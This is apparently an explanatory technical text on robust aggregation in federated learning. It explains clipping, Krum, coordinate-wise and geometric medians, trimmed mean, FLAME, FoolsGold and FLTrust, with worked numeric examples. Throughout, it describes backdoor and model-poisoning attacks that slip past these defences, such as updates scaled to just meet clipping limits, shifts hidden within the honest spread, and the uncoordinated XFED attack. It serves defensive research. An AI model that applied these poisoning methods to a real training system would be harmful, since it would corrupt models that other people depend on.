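Clipping to a limit of 1 scales the update (3, 4), which has norm 5, down to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.3, 0.4), which has norm 0.5, unchanged. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the limit and never exceeds it, so rejecting oversized updates restricts the attacker exactly as much as clipping them. Rejection is worse for honest clients whose updates exceed the limit, because it discards those updates entirely.

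Norm scaling gives every update the same norm $c$, including the short ones:

$$\Delta_k' = c\,\frac{\Delta_k}{\|\Delta_k\|}$$

The server can fix $c$ in advance or use the median norm of the current round, as in the training of the language model Covenant-72B. A minority of malicious clients cannot push the median outside the range of honest norms. However, scaling also lengthens short updates. If the model already handles a client's data well, the client sends a small update that may be mostly noise, and scaling magnifies it.

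Sign aggregation goes further and keeps only the sign of each entry, so (3, −4) becomes (1, −1). The server then moves every parameter by a fixed step $s$ in the direction that most clients voted for:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + s \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{sign}(\Delta_k)\Big)$$

If no entry is zero, every client's vector of signs has norm $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of model parameters. Each client has one vote per parameter, however large its update.

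Finally, the server can clip the updates, average them and add random noise to every parameter:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{clip}_M(\Delta_k) + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is meant to mask small malicious changes. The technique comes from differential privacy, which hides whether any one person's data contributed to a model. The defence uses much less noise than privacy usually requires, so researchers call it weak differential privacy.

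### How far one client can move the average

Suppose $n$ clients have equal weight, the server clips at $M$, and client 1 is malicious. The other clients' terms in the average do not depend on what client 1 sends. Its entire effect is therefore its own term, and

$$\left\|\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{clip}_M(\Delta_1)\right\| = \frac{1}{n}\min\left(\|\Delta_1\|,\ M\right) \le \frac{M}{n}$$

If each of $n$ clients can send an update of size at most $M$, one client can move the average by at most $M/n$, and $f$ malicious clients together by at most $fM/n$. Scaling up an update has no further effect once it has reached the limit. If clients have unequal weights, each client's share of the total weight replaces $1/n$.

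In the three-client example, malicious client A holds a quarter of the examples and sends +12. A limit of 0.5 caps its contribution to the average at 0.125. The average becomes (100 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.3 − 200 × 0.1) / 400 = 0.15, so the parameter moves from 2.0 to 2.15, compared with 5.025 without the limit.

The bound applies to a single round. With 30 clients and a limit of 3, an attacker can move the model by 0.1 per round, or by 10 over 100 rounds if it always pushes in the same direction. Honest clients counteract this only if their own data conflict with the change.

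### Clipping and noise on handwritten digits

In 2019, Sun and colleagues also tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, each with about 100 images. In every round, 30 clients trained a small image-recognition network, making five passes over their own data. One of the 30 was malicious and typically tried to make the model misread the sevens of 30 writers, about 300 images in total.

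The attacker knew the limit, $M$. While training on the backdoor, it repeatedly pulled its model back to within $M/30$ of the global model, then multiplied the difference by 30 so that the update it sent just met the limit. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2, so the three limits tested (3, 5 and 10) left nearly all honest updates unchanged.

A limit of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and barely affected accuracy on ordinary digits. A limit of 5 was not enough by itself, but adding noise weakened the attack further with little loss of accuracy. The amount of noise is unclear because the paper gives 0.025 as the variance in one place and as the standard deviation in another. The noise would be about six times larger if 0.025 is the variance.

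The attack also became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50. The network then had to misclassify sevens in more styles of handwriting, and honest clients held more of the targeted sevens with correct labels.

Sun and colleagues concluded that clipping considerably weakens the known backdoor attacks. They warned that their own attack might not be the best possible within a given size limit, particularly if an attacker could plan over several rounds. They gave no general method for choosing the limit or the amount of noise.

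### Backdoors that fit within the limit

Within a year, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) presented a better attack in *Attack of the Tails*, using backdoor inputs that honest clients hardly ever have. One of their tests used the same 3,383 writers and 30 clients per round, but the targeted sevens came from old Swedish church records, whose handwriting differs from that of the other writers. The server clipped updates at 2, a stricter limit than any Sun and colleagues had tried. The attacker took part in only one round in ten and kept its updates within 1.5.

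Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on photographs and the sentiment of tweets, and found that attacks whose updates had a carefully chosen norm could get past every defence they tried, including clipping. The attack worked better when the examples it targeted were rare. When honest clients held half of these examples with correct labels, the backdoor weakened but still worked fairly well.

They also proved a result that helps to explain why such small updates can be enough. Suppose a slight alteration of size at most $\varepsilon$ to each of $m$ rare inputs would make a clean network give the answer the attacker wants. Under certain conditions, the attacker can instead leave the inputs alone and get the same answers by changing one layer's weights from $W$ to $W'$, with

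$$\|W - W'\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how distinctly that layer represents the examples. The easier it is to fool a network by altering its inputs, the less its parameters need to change to introduce a backdoor. The proof covers a simple type of network and does not give a figure for real systems, but it undermines the idea that a backdoor requires a large update.

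Even attackers who only poisoned their data, and so did not control the norm of their updates, could plant a backdoor despite clipping. In the photograph test, a malicious client labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and otherwise trained normally. Its updates tended to be large, and clipping slowed the attack, but the backdoor still built up over repeated rounds.

*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repetition matters, using four image collections. When one attacker sent a single unboosted update to a finished model, the backdoor worked on average on between 0.07% and 2.69% of inputs, depending on the collection. When the attacker sent unboosted updates in every round for 200 rounds, the backdoor worked on between 86% and 99%. The server used no defence, so these tests do not show how well clipping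 works, but they do show that a persistent attacker can still succeed under a limit that only prevents boosting.

More recent attacks need fewer rounds because they also adapt the trigger. In *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controlled one client in 100 for 50 rounds. With 10 clients per round, that client took part about five times. The attacker searches for a small image pattern that already misleads several differently trained copies of the model, so the poisoned updates don't have to change the model as much. On a standard collection of small photographs, the attack succeeded on 100% of inputs with clipping at 1.0 and on 91% with clipping at 0.1. Combining noise with clipping at 1.0 made no difference.

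Part of this success did not depend on poisoned updates. The pattern fooled a model 50% of the time even when that model had never received a malicious update, so federated learning was not the only weakness. Tight clipping did help against A3FL, an older attack with an adapted trigger. With one malicious client, A3FL's success rate fell from 99% at a clipping limit of 1.0 to 24% at 0.1.

Weak noise can also make the model less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that noise could stop their backdoor on photographs, but that increasing it lowered the model's accuracy, more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary planes. Noise seems to first erase what the model learned from rare examples, whether an attacker or an honest client contributed them.

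### Honest updates of different sizes

Size limits can distort the result even when there is no attacker. Suppose ten honest clients train a model with one parameter, and nine send +1 while the tenth sends −9. The true average is 0. If the server scales every update to length 1, the tenth client's update becomes −1 and the average is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. If it clips at 3, the average is (9 − 3) / 10 = 0.6. If it takes a majority vote on the sign of the updates, the vote is nine to one for increasing the parameter.

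Adding clients does not help if the proportions stay the same, since 900 updates of +1 and 100 of −9 give the same results. Further training does not necessarily correct the error either. Suppose each update is the distance from the current parameter to the value that would suit that client best. With plain averaging, a parameter that starts at 0 stays there. With clipping at 3, it settles at 2/3, where the nine clients' updates of 1/3 each cancel the tenth client's clipped update of −3. With scaling to length 1 and small steps, it ends up close to 1, the value that suits the nine clients best.

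Clipping effectively multiplies a client's weight by $M/\|\Delta_k\|$ whenever its update is longer than the limit $M$. In the example, the tenth client keeps a third of its weight. Raising the limit from 3 to 9 would restore the correct average, but an attacker among the ten clients could then move the average by 0.9 per round instead of 0.3.

An honest client can send a large update because it has more data, even if that data is typical. Wang and colleagues measured updates in the first round of training on photographs and found that clients with more images generally sent larger updates. A clipping limit can therefore reduce the influence of the clients with the most data.

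The typical norm of an honest update also varies between tasks. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), another study of backdoors, reports honest norms of 1.2 for a collection of handwritten characters in round 10, compared with 0.3 for pictures of clothing. A limit that suits the handwriting task would let an attacker on the clothing task send an update four times the usual honest size.

Norms also change during training. Qiao and colleagues found that honest norms kept fluctuating when training started from scratch, which made it hard to set a fixed limit. Updates usually shrink later in training. In Wang and colleagues' digit test, clients reduced their learning rate by 0.2% per round, which halves it after about 350 rounds, while the server's limit stayed at 2. A fixed limit therefore tends to become looser relative to honest updates as training continues.

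*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) shows that the useful range of limits can be narrow. The study used a network without a server, in which 60 participants exchanged updates with their neighbours and each trained its own model to recognise digits. With a limit of 0.05, the models did not learn. A limit of 0.25 reduced the backdoor's success from 100% to 40% but severely lowered accuracy, and at higher limits the attack succeeded almost as often as with no defence.

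Setting separate size limits, 0.1 for updates from neighbours and 1 for a participant's own, solved the problem. After 200 rounds, the backdoor had failed completely and accuracy was 96%. This works because participants can trust their own updates, but a server that does no training has none of its own to rely on.

### Setting the limit from the current updates

The server can calculate a limit in each round from the norms of the updates it receives, rather than guessing one. Qiao and colleagues tested a simple version, which discards the largest and smallest norms and uses the average of the rest as the limit. It weakened older backdoor attacks on three image collections but failed on the handwritten characters, where honest updates had norms large enough for the attacks to fit within the limit.

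Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, developed a rule with proven guarantees, called adaptive robust clipping. The server decides how many malicious clients, $f$, it wants to tolerate among $n$. It then sorts the updates by norm and shortens the longest $k$ of them to the norm of the next longest, where

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor$$

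With 10 clients, one of them malicious, 2 × 1 × 9 / 10 is 1.8, which rounds down to 1, so the server clips one update. With 30 clients, three of them malicious, it clips five. If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the number of clipped updates, $k$, is at least the number of malicious clients, $f$. At least one of the $k+1$ longest updates is then honest, so the attackers cannot raise the limit above the largest honest norm.

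The server still has to choose $f$. If it allows for one malicious client among ten but there are two, both can send very large updates, and the rule will only shorten the longer one to the norm of the other, which gives no protection by itself. If the server sets $f$ too high, it clips more honest clients in every round.

The server first applies adaptive clipping, then combines the clipped updates with a rule such as the median. Researchers often require such a rule to stay close to the average of the honest updates, with an error that depends only on how much those updates differ. Allouah and colleagues proved that clipping at any fixed limit breaks this guarantee. For example, if all honest clients send +10, their updates do not differ, so the guarantee requires a result of 10, but with a limit of 1 the result can be no more than 1. Adaptive clipping preserves the guarantee, although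 the permitted squared error can be up to three times as large.

Allouah and colleagues tested adaptive clipping on photographs with 17 clients, one of them malicious. They tried five attacks and recorded the accuracy under the worst one. With the median used to combine the updates, clipping raised that accuracy from 43% to 69% when the clients' data differed strongly ($\alpha = 0.2$), and from 14% to 63% when they differed even more ($\alpha = 0.075$). Plain averaging without an attacker reached 76.5% and 70%, respectively.

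A fixed limit was less reliable. In a digit-recognition test with very uneven data and three malicious clients, clipping updates at a size of 2 helped when the attackers reversed their updates but failed when they swapped labels.

The advantage of adaptive clipping depends on a good starting point. When Allouah and colleagues multiplied the model's initial parameters by five, accuracy with adaptive clipping fell to about 10%, no better than without it. Plain averaging with no attackers did about as badly from the same starting point, so this is probably a minor drawback in practice.

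A more serious problem is that adaptive clipping cannot distinguish an honest client with a long update from an attacker. With nine updates of +1 and one of −9, it shortens the −9 to −1, and the average is 0.8 whether the −9 came from an honest client or an attacker.

### Measuring from a guess of the average

Ordinary clipping measures an update's distance from zero. If honest updates all lie close to +10, a limit of 1 shrinks every one of them, although they agree with one another. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centred clipping, which measures the distance from a guess of the average, $v$. The server clips each update's difference from the guess to a radius $\tau$, averages the clipped differences and adds the result to the guess:

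$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (\Delta_k - v)\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_k - v\|}\right)$$

If the server's guess is 9.5 and the radius is 1, honest updates near +10 pass unchanged, while a malicious update of +1,000 counts as 10.5. The server can then repeat the step with the improved guess. By default, it uses the previous round's result as its guess and performs the step once.

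Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the method works with up to 10% malicious clients, provided that honest updates are IID. If $\rho^2$ is the average squared distance between two honest updates and $\delta$ the fraction of malicious clients, the expected squared error after $l$ steps is at most

$$3\,(9.7\,\delta)^l\, E_0 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2$$

where $E_0$ is the expected squared error of the initial guess. The first term shrinks with every step, so a poor guess costs time but does not ruin the result. The second term remains. At 10% malicious clients it is $400\rho^2$, which permits an error 20 times the typical distance between honest updates. The researchers did not try to make these constants small, and their experiments went much better than the bound suggests. On photographs divided at random among 25 clients, centred clipping did best against nearly every attack they tried, and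 its accuracy was stable for radii from 0.1 to 1,000.

In most of those experiments, clients sent a running average of their recent gradients instead of only the latest one. Averaging reduces random differences between honest clients, so a small malicious change that persists over many rounds is easier to spot. It also requires clients to take part repeatedly.

Later work has been less favourable to centred clipping. Allouah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown it to improve on other leading defences. In 2025, Qin and colleagues attacked a related rule that limits how far each update can lie from the median, and succeeded on 100% of inputs.

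Centring still requires honest updates to be alike, in that they must lie at similar distances from the guess. If the server starts from the correct average of 0 in the example with nine updates of +1 and one of −9, and uses a radius of 3, the first step moves the guess to 0.6 and the second to 0.66. Further steps bring it closer to two thirds, so each repetition takes the guess further from the correct average.

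| Rule | What the server must choose or know | Result for nine updates of +1 and one of −9 (true average 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting above 3 | The limit | +1 |
| Clipping at 3 | The limit | +0.6 |
| Scaling to length 1 | The common length | +0.8 |
| Scaling to the median norm | That most clients are honest | +0.8 |
| Voting by sign | The size of the step | One step up |
| Clipping at 3 with noise | The limit and the amount of noise | +0.6 on average |
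| Adaptive clipping, then averaging | How many malicious clients to tolerate | +0.8 |
| Centred clipping, one step | The radius and a guess, here 3 and 0 | +0.6 |

Secure aggregation further restricts which methods the server can use. A fixed limit is compatible with secure aggregation because clients can prove that their updates are within the limit. Karimireddy and colleagues note that centred clipping also works, because the server can send out its guess in advance and then needs only the sum of the clipped differences from it. Adaptive clipping and scaling to the median norm require the server to compare the clients' norms, which secure aggregation normally hides.

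## Comparing clients with one another

Clipping does not restrict the direction of a client's update. To judge direction as well, the server can compare the updates it receives in a round and rely on those that agree with most of the others. The server needs no data of its own, but this method assumes that most clients are honest and that honest clients send similar updates.

### Four rules and one outlier

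Suppose five clients send updates for a model with two parameters. A sends (1, 2), B sends (2, 3), C sends (3, 4) and D sends (6, 1). These four are honest, and their updates average (3, 2.5). E is malicious and sends (48, −50). The plain average of all five is (12, −8), so the second parameter moves the wrong way.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proposed a rule that selects the one update with the closest neighbours. They named it Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. If the server allows for $f$ malicious clients among $n$, it gives client $k$ the score

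$$s(k) = \sum_{j \in N(k)} \|\Delta_k - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N(k)$ contains the $n-f-2$ clients whose updates lie closest to that of $k$. The server applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. With five clients and $f = 1$, each client's two nearest neighbours count. B's update has a squared distance of 2 from both A's and C's, so B scores 4. A and C score 10, D scores 38 and E scores 9,278. The server applies B's update, (2, 3).

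The server counts only each update's nearest neighbours because two malicious clients could work together to exploit a score based on distances to all the updates. One would send an extreme update that drags the average of all updates far away, and the other would send that average. The server would choose the second client's update because the average has the smallest sum of squared distances to all the updates.

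Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter $j$:

$$m_j = \mathrm{median}(\Delta_{1,j}, \dots, \Delta_{n,j})$$

The trimmed mean drops the largest and the smallest values, a fraction $\beta$ at each end, and averages the set $U_j$ of clients that remain:

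$$t_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{k \in U_j} \Delta_{k,j}$$

In the example, the values for the first parameter are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 48, and those for the second are −50, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The median is therefore (3, 2), an update that no client sent. Trimming one value at each end leaves 2, 3 and 6 for the first parameter and 1, 2 and 3 for the second, so the trimmed mean is (3.67, 2).

The geometric median, which Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, applied to federated learning, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

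$$\arg\min_v \sum_k \alpha_k \|v - \Delta_k\|$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the weight of client $k$. Squaring the distances would give the ordinary average. Without squaring, a distant update pulls the result no harder than a nearby one of the same weight.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (12, −8) | 13.8 |
| Krum | (2, 3) | 1.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 2) | 0.5 |
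| Trimmed mean | (3.67, 2) | 0.8 |
| Geometric median | about (2.7, 2.6) | 0.3 |

With other numbers, the last four rules would rank in a different order, but all four keep the result near the honest updates. Krum discards three honest updates to do this. Multi-Krum wastes less work by averaging several updates with low scores, and practitioners often prefer it. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slower version, which runs Krum again after each choice. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) say in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that they give the first proof that Multi-Krum itself is robust.

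Krum can also miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest clients' values for each one have a standard deviation of 0.01. Two honest updates then lie about 14 apart. If a malicious client copies an honest update and changes one parameter by 5, which might be enough to ruin the model, its distance from the others rises only to 15. Bulyan, a rule from 2018, fixes this weakness by running Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates and then taking a kind of trimmed mean of that group, but it needs at least $4f+3$ clients.

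Krum, the median and the trimmed mean require the server to see every update, so they do not work under ordinary secure aggregation. Pillutla and colleagues approximate the geometric median using only secure sums. The server sends out a guess, and each client gives its update less weight the further it lies from that guess. The server then needs only the totals to improve the guess. A few repetitions are enough, and they take about three times the communication of plain averaging. A client could misreport its weight, and Pillutla and colleagues note that no scheme of this type can withstand clients that also cheat during aggregation.

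### What the proofs assume

All four rules work only if most clients are honest. As long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median of each parameter lies within the range of the honest values, however extreme the malicious values are. Krum needs slightly more honest clients: $n > 2f + 2$, where $n$ is the total number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious ones.

Like adaptive clipping, Krum and the trimmed mean require the server to set an upper limit on the number of malicious clients, and they lose their protection if there are more. Neither kind of median requires the server to set one.

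The strongest guarantees also assume that honest updates scatter at random around one common mean. In the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, that mean is the true gradient $g$. Let $r$ be the typical distance between an honest update and $g$, measured as a root mean square. The guarantee holds if

$$r\,\sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)} < \|g\|$$

The update that Krum selects then points, on average, in roughly the same direction as $g$. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the square root is about 19.6, so honest updates may differ from the true gradient by only about 5% of its length. Clients can reduce their random errors by using more examples for each step. As training continues, though, the gradient shrinks and the random errors do not, so the condition eventually fails. The proof shows that the model reaches a region where the gradient is small, but malicious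 clients may still be able to steer it within that region.

Yin and colleagues worked out how large the final error can be. Suppose $n$ clients hold $N$ examples each, all from the same distribution, and a fraction $\delta$ of the clients is malicious. If the loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order of

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

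provided that $\beta$ is at least $\delta$ and not much larger. The second term is the ordinary sampling error from $nN$ examples, and the first is what the attackers can add. Yin and colleagues proved that no method can improve on either term. The median has an additional error of the order of $1/N$, which matters when clients have few examples, but its proof tolerates more irregular gradients. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and 10% malicious clients, both terms in the formula equal 0.01, so the attackers would roughly double the error.

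These formulas leave out constant factors, which can be large. Fang, Cao and colleagues pointed out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) that an error a hundred times larger would satisfy the same guarantee. The number of parameters can matter even more. Under weaker assumptions about how honest gradients vary, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean at $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000.

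The geometric median has one guarantee that does not depend on a common mean. If 20% of the total weight is malicious, the result is at most 2.7 times as far from the honest average as the most distant honest update is. This limit is useful only when honest updates lie close together. To prove that training converges, Pillutla and colleagues also assumed that all clients' data come from one distribution.

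The methods worked well against attackers who did not adapt to the rule in use. In 2018, Yin and colleagues divided handwritten digits at random among 40 clients and had two of them train on false labels. Plain averaging then reached 76.8% accuracy, the median 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. With no malicious clients, plain averaging reached 88.0%.

### Harmful updates inside the honest spread

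Honest updates differ by chance even when clients' data come from the same source. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that this variation leaves enough room for an attack. Malicious clients agree on one update that shifts many parameters slightly but stays within the normal spread of honest values.

With 51 clients, the median is the 26th lowest value. If 12 malicious clients all report a low value, the median becomes the 14th lowest of the 39 honest values instead of the 20th. The error for one parameter is small, but the attackers can cause a similar error in every parameter and repeat it in every round. These errors add up over time, whereas honest clients' random errors mostly cancel out.

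Krum is even more vulnerable. In the example with a million parameters, two honest updates lie about 14 apart because each one deviates at random in every parameter. A malicious update that equals the honest average except for a shift of half a standard deviation in every parameter lies only about 11 from each honest update. It is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum will tend to select it. *Cronus* (2019) identifies the large number of parameters as the root cause of the attack's success.

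In 2019, Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on small colour photographs with 51 clients, about 20% of them malicious. The data were IID, the most favourable case for these defences. Relative to training without an attack, accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan and 45% with the trimmed mean. It fell by only 28% with plain averaging, which diluted the malicious shift across all clients. But a server still cannot rely on plain averaging, because a single oversized update would defeat it.

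The same approach can plant a backdoor. When 12 of 51 clients were malicious and the server used Krum or the trimmed mean, the digit recogniser gave the attacker's chosen answer for every image with a certain mark. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within a percentage point of the usual 96.1%. With plain averaging, the backdoor worked on 37% of marked images. The attackers did not need to see other clients' data, because they could estimate how much honest contributions vary from their own data.

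In 2019, Fang and colleagues studied attackers who also know or guess the server's rule. In every round, these attackers look for updates that the rule will accept and that push the global model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise take. On handwritten digits, the attack raised the model's error rate under Krum from 11% to 75%.

In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced two attacks that work without knowledge of the aggregation rule. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK* that the Min-Max attack stays inconspicuous by keeping the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The Min-Sum attack similarly limits the sum of squared distances between the malicious update and the honest ones. Both attacks can use more extreme updates when honest clients' updates vary more.

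Later tests of these attacks gave mixed results. *FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum did no real damage in practical federated learning, even when the server had no defence. Earlier studies had mostly tested them with clients that took few training steps per round. With longer local training, the permitted shift was too small to cancel the honest clients' progress. Researchers still use both attacks as test cases, along with that of Baruch and colleagues, for example in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*.

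In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. On colour photographs, with IID data and one gradient step per round, the attack of Baruch and colleagues lowered average accuracy across all the defences only from 74.7% to 74.4%, while sending random noise lowered it to 52.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's small effect to its formula, which gave too small a shift and would have needed adjusting by hand.

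Their results for digits with IID data, averaged over eight model-poisoning attacks, are less encouraging for the defences:

| Rule | Accuracy with one gradient step per round | Accuracy with several local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 75.1% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 72.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 70.3% | 65.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 75.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9% | 85.9% |
| Geometric median | 66.2% | 81.8% |

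Without an attack, accuracy averaged 96.9% and 98.5%, respectively, across all the defences. Only the coordinate-wise median clearly beat plain averaging in both settings. An average over eight attacks can hide large differences, since a rule may stop one attack completely and fail against another. Even so, Krum and the trimmed mean gave little or no overall benefit here, although the data met the assumption that honest clients are alike.

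### Too different or too alike

Other defences compare the directions of updates. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_j\rangle}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two well-known defences use it in opposite ways.

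FLAME, published in 2022, treats clients that differ from the rest as suspicious. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server groups the clients by cosine similarity and keeps those whose directions differ little. It then clips their updates to the median norm, averages them and adds noise.

FoolsGold (2018) treats clients as suspicious if their updates are too similar. It was designed to counter an attacker who registers many fake clients, known as Sybils, and gives them all the same goal. Their updates will resemble one another, while honest clients with different data will send more varied updates. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds and compares the totals, mainly for the parameters that most directly determine the model's answers. The more a client's total resembles another's, the less weight the client gets.

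FLAME suits a group of hospitals that have similar patients and the same type of scanner. Their honest updates point in similar directions, so a hospital that sends a very different update stands out. FoolsGold would reduce the weight of the honest hospitals because their updates are alike, and would leave a single attacker with an unusual update at full weight.

If the hospitals specialise in different diseases, their honest updates point in many directions. FLAME may then find no compact majority and discard updates from honest hospitals. FoolsGold suits this group better, provided the attacker controls several clients and gives them all the same task. It also relies on earlier rounds, so it works poorly for phones.

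Some of Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On digits with one gradient step per round, FLAME averaged 94.4% under attack with IID data and FoolsGold averaged 85.1%. When the clients' data differed ($\alpha = 0.5$), FLAME fell to 55.0% but FoolsGold only to 81.1%. With several local steps, however, FLAME did better in both cases, averaging 85.9% against FoolsGold's 73.4% on IID data and 70.9% against 41.5% on differing data. How clients train therefore seems to matter as much as how their data differ. FoolsGold was also sensitive to its settings and did not run properly on colour photographs.

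### Attackers who do not coordinate

Most attacks designed to get past these rules rely on malicious clients sharing information and agreeing on what to send. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, consider this unrealistic for large systems. In a network of a million phones, an attacker with 20% of the clients would have to keep 200,000 infected phones in contact without anyone noticing. They designed an attack, also called XFED, in which malicious clients never communicate with one another.

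Each malicious client trains normally, then moves its local model in a harmful direction calculated from that model alone. It uses the global model's movement in earlier rounds to estimate how large a change will pass the defence. The malicious clients still move their models in nearly the same direction, probably because all clients start each round from the same global model and end up with similar local models.

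Mouri and colleagues tested the attack with 20% malicious clients. For handwritten digits with IID data, they report how many percentage points of accuracy the stronger of two variants cost, compared with older attacks whose clients could share information:

| Rule | XFED | Attack by Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | Attack by Baruch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 85.2 | 17.7 | 5.0 |
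| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 13.6 | 6.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | not tested | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | not tested | 34.1 | 11.3 |

In the table, XFED outperforms earlier attacks by a wide margin against FLAME and FoolsGold, and 5% malicious clients were enough to break both defences. Its advantage is modest or absent against the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, although Mouri and colleagues conclude that XFED wins by a wide margin in almost all cases.

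FLAME lost almost as much accuracy as plain averaging. One possible reason is that the attack's formula changes only the length of the honest local model and keeps its direction. A defence that looks for unusual directions could easily miss such a change.

XFED also worked in a simulation of cross-device training in which the server picked 500 of 50,000 clients per round. Removing the need for coordination makes the attack easier, but the attacker still has to get malware onto a substantial share of the devices.

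Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum when the server has no trusted data and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. In their test on colour photographs with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, Multi-Krum still lost 21.9 percentage points, the smallest loss among the four classical rules they tested. The median lost 26.1, the trimmed mean 51.2 and plain averaging 76.5.

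## Scoring updates on data the server trusts

Comparing clients with one another works only while honest clients form a recognisable majority. A server with some data of its own can instead score each update separately, so in principle a single honest client is enough. The defence then depends on this reference dataset being representative of honest clients' data. The dataset is often small, with around 100 examples and checked labels. A company might build one by paying people to label images or asking its employees to type on a test keyboard.

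### Comparing updates with the server's own

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, had the server train on its reference data as if it were a client. Each round has four steps:

1. The server trains the current global model on the reference data and obtains its own update, $\Delta_0$.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between $\Delta_0$ and each client's update. This is the client's trust score, $T_k$, except that the server sets negative scores to zero.
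3. It rescales every client's update to the norm of $\Delta_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

$$T_k = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k T_k}\sum_k T_k\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k$$

Suppose a keyboard model has two parameters, the first mainly for English and the second mainly for Finnish. The server's reference text is all in English, and training on it gives the update (2, 0). Three clients take part:

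| Client | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest, writes English | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) |
| B, honest, writes Finnish | (−3, 4) | −0.6 | 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| C, malicious | (40, −30) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) |

The weighted average is about (1.8, −0.5). Plain averaging would have given (13.3, −8.7), so FLTrust prevents most of the damage. But B has no influence, and C pushes the Finnish parameter down by 0.5, whereas the two honest clients alone would have averaged (0, 2) and moved it up. C only has to send an update within 90 degrees of the server's to get a positive score, and the server has no data to check the Finnish parameter.

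Adding Finnish text to the reference data only partly helps. If the server's update became (0, 2), the same as the honest average, C would score zero and B would score 0.8. But A's update is at right angles to (0, 2), so A would now score zero too.

In 2020, Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 30 to 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 100 reference examples. Attacks meant to lower accuracy, including one designed against FLTrust, left the error rate at most 4 percentage points above that of plain averaging with no attacker. Under the attack designed against FLTrust, the error rate on colour photographs was 20% with FLTrust, 58% with Krum and 82% with the median. FLTrust withstood this attack with 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset. The clients' contributions were still necessary, since a model trained only on the 100 reference examples misclassified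 21% of handwritten digits, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

The conditions were favourable. Every client took part in every round and trained for a single step. The researchers also drew the reference data from the clients' pooled examples, which a real server cannot see.

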